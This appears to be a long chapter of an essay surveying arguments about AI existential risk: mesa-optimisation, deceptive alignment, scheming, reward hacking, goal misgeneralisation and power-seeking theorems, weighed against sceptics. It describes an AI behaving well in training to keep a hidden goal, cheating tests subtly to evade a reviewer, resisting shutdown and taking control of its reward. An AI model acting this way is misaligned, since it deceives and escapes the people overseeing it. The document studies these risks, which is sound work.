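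$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training picks the weights $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the base objective. That policy is the one scoring best on the mesa-objective those weights encode. Training scores only behaviour, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour get the same score.

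Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour and the same reward during training. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, an agent with the objective "reach something red" will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation.

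Hubinger and colleagues define the *inner alignment problem* as making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and the *outer alignment problem* as making the base objective match what people intend. AIXI has only the outer problem, because its equation contains the reward signal itself rather than a learned substitute.

### When training would favour search

Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a planner for it. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to help where situations are too varied for stored rules to cover, and they illustrate this with a toy model.

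Let $P$ be the total amount of selection that training can apply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The environment contains $N$ situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can spend all of $P$ on tuning rules, which gives each situation $P/N$ bits. Alternatively, it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of search whenever it acts. The selection behind each action is then

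$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The network searches only for the situation it currently faces, so $x$ is not divided by $N$. Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and building a network capable of 10 bits of search, enough to pick the best of about a thousand options, requires 500.

| Number of situations | Rules only | Half spent on building search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 |

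Rules win with few situations, search wins with many, and the two break even at 50.

Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifying assumptions. The most important one for language models is that no two situations share a good policy. The van policy trained on varied road reports needed only one threshold for all the reports. Tasks such as answering customers' emails overlap at least as much, and a rule that works for a thousand of them makes $N$ much smaller than the number of tasks.

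They list several other influences:

- *Compression*. Training tends to favour simple solutions. A general method for solving mazes can take less space to store than every turn of one long maze.
- *Predicting people*. People plan, so a network that models them may acquire planning machinery that it can reuse.
- *Memory*. A system that can store intermediate results has more room for search.
- *Time*. A penalty on slow computation favours stored rules.
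- *Reachability*. Gradient descent moves in small steps that mostly have to improve the score. Half a planner may be no better than none.

Language models train on widely varied human text and can use the text they have already written as memory, and both of these facts point towards search. But Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building search into the program reduces the benefit of learning it. A developer who samples many answers and keeps those that pass a verifier may therefore weaken the pressure on the network to do its own search.

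### Good behaviour as a strategy

Suppose a mesa-optimiser has the wrong objective and comes to understand its own training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it could then behave well in order to keep that objective, which they call *deceptive alignment*. They give three conditions:

1. Its objective extends across weight updates, so it covers what happens after the next change to the network.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for some base objective, and it has some idea of what that objective is.
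3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because it can do something about it.

A policy whose goal covers only the current run has no reason to preserve that goal for later runs, so it acts on the goal during training. A policy without information about how training selects policies also has no reason to delay acting on its goal. The same is true of a policy that predicts training will never end, because it would have no later period in which to pursue its goal freely.

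Ngo and colleagues illustrate the argument with a diagram from Steinhardt. Training uses a reward function $R^*$, under which the best action is always $a^*$. The policy plans with a different reward function $R$, which its weights encode and under which another action, $a^R$, gives the highest immediate reward. Hubinger and colleagues give a numerical example in a grid world. A robot is rewarded for reaching corner A, so $a^*$ is walking to A. Its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible, so $a^R$ is walking to B. It makes five runs, and its weights can change only after the first two. If it goes to B during training, the update replaces its goal with A.

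| Run | Short-sighted policy | Far-sighted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | B, and training then changes its goal to A | A |
| 2 (training) | A | A |
| 3 to 5 (after training) | A each time | B each time |
| Total visits to B | 1 | 3 |

The short-sighted policy counts only the current run, where B is better than A, so it goes to B and loses its goal. After that, it does what its trainers wanted. The far-sighted policy counts visits to B over all five runs. Going to B in the first run gives a total of 1, while going to A in the first two runs gives 3, so it goes to A until its weights can no longer change.

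The far-sighted robot has a better training record than the short-sighted one, and the same record as a robot that really aims for A. Ngo and colleagues add that training would keep reinforcing the wrong goal, since that goal produces the rewarded behaviour. A good record also makes people more likely to trust the policy and deploy copies of it.

Deception is worthwhile only if the robot thinks its goal is likely enough to survive training. If it puts that chance at $q$, good behaviour gives an expected $3q$ visits to B, which is more than 1 only if $q$ is above a third. With 3,000 runs after training, a chance of one in 3,000 would break even. An ambitious long-term goal can therefore make deception worthwhile even when the goal is unlikely to survive.

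In *Scheming AIs*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2023) doubts that goals would survive training so easily. He imagines a person who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. That person might well end up obsessed with bricks or preferring different charities.

Researchers also disagree about what happens to a policy's goal once the policy behaves well purely for strategic reasons. The goal then has almost no effect on behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues infer that training puts little pressure on the goal to change, so it stays more or less fixed apart from random drift. Katja Grace argues, in a point Carlsmith takes up, that if any long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour, nothing keeps the current one in place and it could wander. A policy that foresaw this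 would have less reason to deceive anyone.

### The planner moved into the weights

The far-sighted robot predicts what training will do to it, scores two courses of action and picks the better one. An explicit planner does the same when it decides whether to disable its off switch. A programmer writes the explicit planner's calculation, whereas Hubinger and colleagues suppose that gradient descent finds the robot's and stores it in the weights. Their argument still needs a planner, because a policy that reproduces trained habits doesn't score and compare courses of action.

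In a footnote, they say they assume that search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

The sceptical essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* identifies the same assumption in deceptive alignment and in Ajeya Cotra's scenario, in which a model learns to maximise reward and seizes control to secure it. The essay calls this assumption consequentialist planning and divides it into two parts. The first is that training gives policies preferences about outcomes that hold in every context and extend beyond the current episode. The second is that policies plan to bring about whatever those preferences rank highly.

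The essay accepts that AI systems will have goals in a weaker sense. If a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever, and walks six when the experimenter moves the lever further away, it makes sense to say the rat is heading for the lever. A language model that fixes failing code to help its user shows similar flexibility, but the user's request sets that goal, and the goal may last no longer than the conversation. Flexible pursuit of a goal is fairly easy to observe, and it falls well short of what deceptive alignment requires.

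### Whether reward becomes the goal

AIXI maximises reward, but *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent trained on reward need not do the same. In Turner's view, reward only strengthens behaviour, so the trained agent need not represent reward at all, let alone have it as a goal.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The computations active at that moment are mostly about trash, so training strengthens habits such as grabbing trash when it comes into view. Even after the robot learns that the button changes its weights, it has no obvious reason to press the button itself. Doing so would train it to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

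One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced people who want food and friends. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a red goal, selection for reward is equally selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so it doesn't single out reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the most reward, but they assume a learner that takes account of every possibility, including a highly rewarding drug on the other side of the world, and real agents don't explore that thoroughly.

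Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward and kill people to protect it, but knows of no trained system that becomes more like AIXI as it improves. If Turner is right, warnings derived from AIXI's equation need separate support before they apply to trained networks. The PPO agents that relieved their simulated needs and left the task unsolved fit Turner's account. They could reach the easy reward during training, and their habit of taking it grew stronger.

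In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the claim in his 2022 essay to methods such as PPO, which involve no planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records Gwern Branwen's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. This is clearly true of PlaNet. The 2022 essay also did not analyse the fact that language models learn what reward is during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner later judged reward-seeking more likely for this reason, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

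Turner's argument is also weaker against deceptive alignment than against wireheading. The robot's goals concern trash, but it is still a planner. It leaves the button alone because it predicts that pressing it would change those goals. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope remarks that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse.

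### Rules of thumb in place of search

A stronger challenge is that training may produce no central planner at all. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, expect a network to learn many rules of thumb that are triggered by different situations. They see a goal as a summary that people apply to the resulting behaviour. They object to picturing a network as a general-purpose planner that could be given any goal. Such a planner, they argue, would have to store information that its current goal never uses, and training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

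Belrose and Pope also doubt that an inner search would pose much danger even if it existed. A hospital system might ask a language model for $N$ possible operation plans, score each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and pick the safest. This system meets the definition of an optimiser, but a very large $N$ would mostly turn up plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They see no reason for the system to produce a plan to blackmail the management into cancelling surgery.

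The example is convincing for a classifier trained on old hospital plans, because it scores new plans by how closely they resemble the old ones. It is less convincing for a search like PlaNet's, which scores a plan by the state its world model predicts the plan will lead to. A plan that used blackmail could score highly in such a search if the blackmail would work and the world model were good enough to predict that.

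Carlsmith's view lies between the two. He thinks a network's goals will quite likely be a "tangled kludge" of heuristics, impulses and habits of attention, which would make it harder for training to redirect the whole network towards a new long-term goal. But he thinks explicit goals can explain behaviour. Someone who books a flight because they want to be in New York has represented an outcome and worked out how to reach it, even if their brain is messy.

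### Counting possible goals

If training does produce a planner, the next question is which goal it will have. Carlsmith calls a model a *schemer* if it performs well in training as a way to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers counts the goals that are compatible with high reward:

1. If training rewards gold coins, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It must value coins in the current episode, something closely tied to them, or reward itself.
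2. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because each of these goals gives it a reason to collect the coins for now.
3. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among models that get high reward.
4. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the last step as stated, since people build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. Suppose there were $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent could halve the candidates, 100 steps would cancel that advantage, and large training runs can involve more than a million steps. He keeps a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so without a good reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight.

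Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network is trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Virtually all of these functions get most other problems wrong, yet trained networks do generalise to problems they haven't seen. Networks that fit the training data and fail elsewhere do exist, since researchers can deliberately train them, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the assumption that every candidate is equally likely should be rejected in both its strict and hazy forms.

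Critics of the essay objected that it should have counted settings of a network's weights, since those are what training searches over. A simple function needs few of the weights, which leaves the rest free to take many values, so more settings implement simple functions than complicated ones. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks generalise. These critics think this count still favours schemers, because a schemer can have almost any simple goal.

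*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle from probability theory to show how much the answer can depend on the method of counting. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint is chosen at random. Counting goals has the same problem. The post concludes that counts give some evidence, but less the further the method is from how developers actually train systems.

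Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that knowing one thing training favours doesn't reveal what else it favours. Suppose Bob's town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob goes golfing. We can infer little from that about whether he will eat at one of its thousand Chinese restaurants or one of its hundred Mexican ones. The success of deep learning counts against scheming only if schemers lack whatever feature training favours. A schemer can be seen as generalising perfectly, since it pursues the same goal before and after deployment.

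This seems right, and it makes counting much less important than evidence about what training favours. The two sides agree more about that evidence than their titles suggest. Belrose and Pope point out that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer must change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle cue that it has escaped supervision. Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably outweighs the advantage of a schemer's simpler goal.

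Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25%, while Belrose and Pope put it at perhaps 0.1% or less. But Carlsmith's figure is for a model that is already coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than people at its tasks. Someone who accepted the 25% but thought there was only a 1% chance that training would produce such a model would put the overall chance of scheming at 0.25%. Part of the gap may therefore come from disagreement about whether training will produce a planner at all.

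## The risk argument restated for learned policies

Hubinger and colleagues located the planner in the learned weights instead of the program, but they still defined it strictly, as a search guided by an objective that the network explicitly represents. Nobody could point to an objective function inside a language model, so an argument that required one was hard to apply. Between 2020 and 2022, other researchers tried to reach similar conclusions from weaker assumptions.

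### Agency as a matter of degree

In 2020, Richard Ngo set out to summarise other people's arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people, might threaten humanity. He found the early work less relevant to modern machine learning and the later work scattered, so the summary became his own argument, *AGI safety from first principles*.

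He was dissatisfied with the available accounts of what it means for an AI to have a goal. He shared Shah's objection to utility functions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, but this helps only someone who already knows which goals the system is likely to have. And Ngo was unsure what, if anything, a human brain "explicitly represents". He described goal-directedness instead as a set of abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

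- *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence*: all of it works towards the plan it judges best.
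- *Flexibility*: it changes the plan when circumstances change.

On this account, AIXI plans to an extreme degree but has no self-awareness, because its equation places it outside the world it acts on. A GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist, since it sends drivers around traffic. Ngo thought an AI would seek power as a means to its ends only if it combined these abilities with goals large enough for power to be useful.

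Ngo didn't expect agency to appear automatically as systems became more intelligent. He thought training would have to select for it. A model trained only to answer questions might learn to answer ones no human can and still have none of the six abilities. A system that competed with others in a complex simulated world would do better if it planned further ahead. He also expected commercial pressure to favour more agentic systems because they would be more useful.

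He also argued that goals can extend beyond the conditions that produced them. People evolved in small groups, and some of them now work to affect the whole world centuries from now. But he noted that humanity conquered the planet through many individuals each extending their influence a little, which didn't require anyone to plan over centuries.

Ngo's version doesn't assume that language models are expected-utility maximisers, so the objection that they aren't doesn't defeat it. The drawback is that it has no clear threshold for how much planning, at what scale, makes a system dangerous.

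### Planning without a utility function

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the argument a sharper threshold without relying on utility functions. He considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They engage in *agentic planning*, making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They also have *strategic awareness*, meaning that this model predicts reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve. Such a system could predict what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

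His argument is that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great harm, for instance more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
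5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of the first premise at about 65% and the chance of all six at about 5%, which implies about an 8% chance that the other five all hold if the first does. In May 2022 he raised his estimate for all six to more than 10%.

For his argument, the system only has to come close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it plans. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero meet that standard, but thermostats don't. He explicitly did not assume that the system contains an explicit objective function, maximises expected utility, plans in every situation, or has simple or constant objectives. Several systems can also meet the standard together. One might generate business plans, another predict their earnings, and a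 third predict whether human judges would find them legal. The combination would plan like a chief executive, although none of its parts would.

A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner in the risk argument's sense unless it writes the plan to bring about some outcome. Text that contains planning is therefore weaker evidence of such a planner than it looks.

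Carlsmith's main reason for expecting agentic planners is that they would be useful. Running a company or a research programme seems to require choosing actions for their likely effects. But he thought people had a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI would need for a task, and he would be substantially reassured if other kinds of system turned out to do the same work. He also considered whether the argument could leave out agency and rely only on how trained behaviour generalises, but he judged that the case for expecting power-seeking is strongest when it includes something like agentic planning. His version still assumes that systems behave like planners, though not that they use the planner's equation.

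### Cotra's account of ordinary training

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, asked what would happen if a company simply scaled up a familiar method. In her story a company called Magma trains a single network, Alex, on tasks ranging from software development to novel-writing, using reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. She made three assumptions:

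- Magma tries to build the most powerful model it can, without pausing.
- The method keeps working until Alex can advance science and technology on its own.
- Magma works hard to prevent everyday misbehaviour but takes only basic precautions against a takeover.

If all three assumptions hold, Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She adopted the ones about racing and safety effort as a starting point for discussion, without claiming they were true.

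The people who rate Alex's work make systematic mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes gets more reward than an honest one. Alex understands how they judge, and training favours whatever gets the most reward, so Alex learns to always look safe and to deceive them when deception is rewarded more. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Magma then deploys many copies of Alex, which do research faster than people can follow, and at some point the best way to secure high reward is to take control of the reward. If people notice an attempt and penalise it, they may only teach Alex to be more patient.

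Cotra assumes that Magma's training turns Alex into a creative long-term planner, because Magma wants one and trains for it. She doesn't derive this from a theorem about rational agents. The assumption is hard to dismiss, since companies do want such systems, but her story offers no independent reason to think training will succeed in producing one.

### Reward hacking and situational awareness

Ngo and colleagues consider the same kind of training but tie each step of the argument to published experiments. They assume that developers pretrain one large network, then fine-tune it on many computer tasks using a reward function learned from human feedback, without programming in a planning step.

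The restated argument starts with misspecified reward and the reward hacking it allows. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw. The policy instead learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked to the raters like a grasp.

Careful supervision might catch such tricks, but catching them is harder if the policy has *situational awareness*, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances in choosing actions. Such a policy would know, for example, which behaviour its supervisors are looking for and how people are likely to train it. Ngo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to encourage situational awareness because it helps on ordinary tasks. For instance, a policy that knows the limits of its own knowledge gives better-calibrated answers.

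A later version of the paper reports two small tests of GPT-4. A version of the model from early 2023 correctly answered 85% of two-choice questions about models of its kind, such as whether human feedback changes their weights. GPT-4 also identified without error which news articles could have been in its pretraining data, using its knowledge of the cut-off date. The researchers asked the model directly in both tests, but the argument depends on a policy applying such knowledge without prompting. Ngo and colleagues call prompted answers only a step towards that.

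A situationally aware policy could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flawed reward only where supervisors wouldn't notice. This resembles scheming but only requires the policy to detect that different behaviour earns reward in different parts of its training, as Ngo and colleagues explain in an endnote. They cite an experiment on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, suspend unwanted behaviour and resume it afterwards. These organisms don't plan, so this part of the restated argument applies to systems that aren't planners.

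### Keys and chests

Ngo and colleagues define a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour for its predicted outcomes. This definition covers both PlaNet and a single network that plans implicitly. It is looser than Hubinger's because the network needn't contain a reward or utility function. But it is quite demanding if "consistently" is read strictly, since the policy must then pursue the outcome even when doing so serves no further purpose.

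One example of a policy learning the wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent moves through a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. The mazes had twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in testing.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version with more lopsided numbers, which makes the problem easy to see. Suppose reaching any key or chest takes 10 steps.

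| | Training maze: 3 keys, 10 chests | Test maze: 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Most chests the agent can open | 3 | 3 |
| Steps needed if it takes keys only to open chests | 60 | 60 |
| Steps needed if it takes every key first | 60 | 130 |

In the training maze, both policies earn the same reward in the same time. In practice, an agent that also values keys tends to collect them slightly too early, so training weakly corrects it. If the test ends after 100 steps, the agent that collects all ten keys first earns no reward.

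The agent in the 2021 experiment opened chests as it went, but it made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This is goal misgeneralisation. An agent that kept bumping into walls would instead show what Ngo and colleagues call *capability misgeneralisation*. More skill would help that agent, but it would only make the 2021 agent faster at collecting keys it did not need.

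It's doubtful, though, that the agent was planning. Occasionally it spent the rest of a test trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. That looks more like attraction to the sight of keys than a prediction about owning them. In a maze, the two lead to much the same behavior. But the risk argument requires the agent to make predictions, because an agent drawn to the sight of keys has no reason to care whether someone is about to switch it off.

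More varied training can fix a simple case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the far right of the level. The agent learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the researchers placed coins at random within the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Ngo and colleagues agree that a wider range of tasks removes many such accidental correlations, but they expect some to remain.

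### How training could reinforce the wrong goal

Ngo and colleagues use a simple rule to predict what an advanced policy will want. Other things being equal, it is more likely to learn a goal that correlates more consistently with reward. They see three ways in which a misaligned goal could do so:

1. *The reward is wrong in a consistent way.* If human raters often hold false beliefs, convincing them earns more than telling them the truth, and the policy may learn the goal of being convincing.
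2. *The policy fixates on the feedback mechanism.* It may learn a goal such as a high recorded score, which would give it a reason to wirehead even if the reward function were perfect.
3. *Something in the environment happens to accompany reward.* Keys did so in the maze. Many real tasks require resources, so a policy might learn to want resources for their own sake.

Ngo and colleagues argue that a highly capable model could understand what its developers wanted and still have different goals, because training determines its goals and selects for high reward and simplicity. A model may well learn good goals alongside bad ones. But if it values both honesty and making money, and its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, a wide search for ways to make money will tend to find the ones that its idea of honesty allows and ours doesn't.

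The maze agent's goal was harmless because it concerned one maze. The risk argument made by Ngo and colleagues therefore depends on policies learning goals that apply over long periods, at large scales and in unfamiliar situations. Training might produce such goals. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French, so it seems to have learned something more general than the training required. A goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". Developers may also train models directly on long tasks, such as scientific research.

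The older argument, that a rational agent keeps raising its probability of success and so never stops gathering resources, appears only in an endnote as an additional reason. The paper's case would be nearly as strong without it.

From there they argue much as Bostrom did. They say that survival, resources and influence help with many broad goals, and they cite theorems about which policies tend to seek power. A policy that understood its training could also behave well to protect its goals, which is called deceptive alignment. Penalising power-seeking might only teach the policy to seek power discreetly. Their sketches of how people might lose control include AI assistants that gradually take over decisions in companies and governments, and AI systems that design new weapons.

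### The premises side by side

The restatements made the premises easier to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's premises as separate claims and lists situational awareness as a precondition alongside his strategic awareness. The two differ, since a model might know that it is in training without understanding the value of power, or understand politics very well without ever applying that knowledge to itself.

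| Classic premise | Restated premise | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The program scores predicted outcomes with a utility function. | The policy often selects behaviour by predicting outcomes, whether or not anyone wrote a planning step. | Whether networks contain predictions of outcomes, and whether changing those predictions changes what the network does |
| The agent has an accurate model of the world. | The policy knows what it is and how people train it, and understands what power would achieve. | Whether models use this knowledge unprompted, for instance by acting differently when they detect a test |
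| Almost any goal is possible, and designers may write down the wrong one. | Training reinforces unintended goals that accompany reward. | Behaviour in situations where the intended goal and a likely substitute recommend different actions |
| The goal has no limit in time or space. | Goals generalise beyond the tasks and time spans of training. | Whether a model keeps pursuing an outcome after its task ends, or across unrelated tasks |
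| An exact maximiser gathers resources and resists shutdown. | Policies with broad, misaligned goals tend to seek power. | Whether models resist shutdown or acquire access when no instruction or past reward explains it |
| A self-improving machine outstrips humanity. | Systems that are very good at powerful tasks gain control through wide deployment. | Skill at such tasks, and how much authority people hand over |

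The rows about planning and time span matter most for sceptics. A model could satisfy the other restated premises by knowing its situation, having odd tendencies and being very capable, but still fall short of the systems Bostrom described because it might not try to bring about anything beyond its current task.

### Goals for one task and goals for every task

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* objects that nobody has shown training will produce the lasting, context-independent preferences that Hubinger's and Cotra's arguments assume.

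Suppose a model helps one user get to a meeting next Thursday and helps another with a scientific question. It plans towards an outcome on each task, and the meeting happens well after the conversation ends. But the outcomes come from the users' requests, and only the model's way of working stays the same, roughly "do the requested task, honestly and without causing harm". The essay compares this model with a deceptive one that scores equally well in training. The deceptive model needs everything the helpful model has, plus a permanent goal and a way to judge when to act on it, so it isn't obvious why it would be simpler for training to produce.

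The essay uses the same point against the suggestion by Ngo and colleagues that unrestricted goals are simpler. That suggestion is persuasive only if a narrow goal is a broad goal with a restriction attached. Many ordinary goals, such as baking bread or winning a particular chess match, have an end point without any added restriction.

It also separates two versions of instrumental convergence. On the weak version, an agent has some reason to protect itself. On the strong version, protecting itself is the best choice given everything it values. Someone who likes money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people who like money don't. In the earlier calculation, an agent does better by disabling its off switch whenever the cost of doing so, $c$, is less than $pV$, the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of finishing. A policy that cares about following instructions has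 an extra cost for disobeying, and the argument doesn't specify how large that cost is.

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, try to supply the missing argument from the difficulty of the work. Both were at MIRI. They consider AI that can do science on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can specify the steps of such a project in advance, so people have to specify it by its result. The obstacles are too varied for training to store an answer to each, so the system must work out new strategies as it goes, and what successful strategies have in common is that they lead to the result. They define a consequentialist goal by the condition

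$$I(a_{0..t};\, g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $a_{0..t}$ are the system's early actions, $s_{t..t+k}$ is a short stretch of the future, $g$ records whether the goal was achieved, and $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about another. The condition holds when an observer who already knows how things turned out would learn almost nothing more about success from knowing the early actions. Curing a patient meets the condition, because the patient is cured regardless of how the researchers found the cure. A rule such as "always act kindly" does not, because whether the system followed it depends on its early actions.

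Barnett and Gillen's argument doesn't require optimal planning, and it allows for systems that have constraints as well as goals. They worry that simple constraints fail under pressure. For example, a system that never states a falsehood can still mislead people by choosing which truths to reveal.

Barnett and Gillen's argument gives a good reason to expect planning, and a better one than the theorems about preferences, because it starts from what people will want AI to do. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that the argument shows only that the system pursues some outcome on each task. A takeover story needs a single outcome that the system pursues on every task. Similarly, every employee in a firm may have a project without all of them sharing one. Barnett and Gillen see little reason at first for a trained system to have completely stable goals.

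I think the reply is logically correct but rules out less risk than it appears to. One commenter on the essay asked how long an episode is, and pointed out that an AI able to hack could make its episode as long as it liked. A system whose goal covers only one episode could also build a successor with a permanent goal. The essay's author conceded that sufficiently long training episodes increase the risk.

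Its objection to Cotra is similar. Reward is a quantity in a training process, so a model that cared about reward after deployment would have to extend the concept to situations where reward is undefined. The model might instead please its raters when they are rating it and otherwise behave as before. But in Cotra's story Magma keeps training Alex on its work after deployment, so reward remains defined for as long as people stay in charge. The objection applies better to what Alex would want after people lose control.

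### Rewards from a program instead of a person

The training that Ngo and colleagues and Cotra describe now looks dated, because developers also train models on tasks that a verifier can check. Neither account excludes such training. Ngo and colleagues allow for hard-coded rewards in an endnote, and the *Appendices* to Cotra's essay cover "human feedback and automated rewards". The change affects some premises of the risk argument more than others.

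A verifier can't be persuaded, so it matters less that raters' false beliefs could lead a policy to adopt the goal of being convincing. If a mathematics problem has one known answer, a policy may have little to exploit beyond a lucky guess. But a program can pass its tests either because it works or because it detects the tests and prints the expected results. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The company then adds a reviewer, and any cheating the reviewer catches earns −1.

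| Way of working | Chance of passing | Chance the reviewer catches it | Average reward without reviewer | Average reward with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Crude cheat | 95% | 30% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Subtle cheat | 90% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

With a reviewer in place, a crude cheat is a bad choice, but a subtle one still earns more reward than honest work. Ngo and colleagues predicted this effect for human feedback, and it applies unchanged to verifiers. Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to cheat subtly without any planning, provided the policy sometimes tries the subtle cheat in training.

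Fixation on the feedback mechanism is easier to imagine in an agent than in a chat model. A chat model can influence a rater only through its answers, whereas an agent with a command line may be able to access the files that its verifier reads. A verifier that checks only the result also doesn't reward how the model reached it, while human raters at least reward a model for appearing honest and harmless.

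Checkable tasks can also be long, and a single reward at the end of hundreds of actions favours policies that keep track of what those actions are leading to. This supports the premise that training produces planning. It is weaker evidence on whether the resulting goals last beyond the task, since each task comes with its own definition of success. A model whose only goal is to finish its current task has no reason to resist shutdown afterwards, but it does have a reason to resist until the task is finished, and developers decide how long the tasks are.

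## Power-seeking theorems, from optimal policies to trained ones

The restated argument still relies on Bostrom's informal claim that many different goals give a system reason to stay switched on and gain influence. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers proved mathematical versions of this claim, first for agents that always act optimally and later for agents that learned their goals in training.

### Power as average optimal value

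Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat a state as powerful if an agent in it could achieve a wide range of goals. (Alexander Turner, who led the work, later wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*.) Their agent moves through a finite set of states and always knows which one it is in. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to every state. The power of a state $s$ is

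$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\, V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \,\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect starting from $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$ shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so an agent with $\gamma$ near 1 cares about the distant future almost as much as about the next step. The expectation averages over many reward functions because the definition is meant to measure how well placed an agent is whatever its goal. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

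Suppose an agent can shut down, which is final, or stay on and then move to one of three other final states. The reward of each state is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one such number. The switched-on state has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

Without discounting, only the final state's reward determines which action is best, because the agent stays there forever. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are reached by staying on, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. (This equals the power of 3/4 only by coincidence.) The result depends on the agent being far-sighted. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent compares only the next two states, and staying on is better for half of reward functions.

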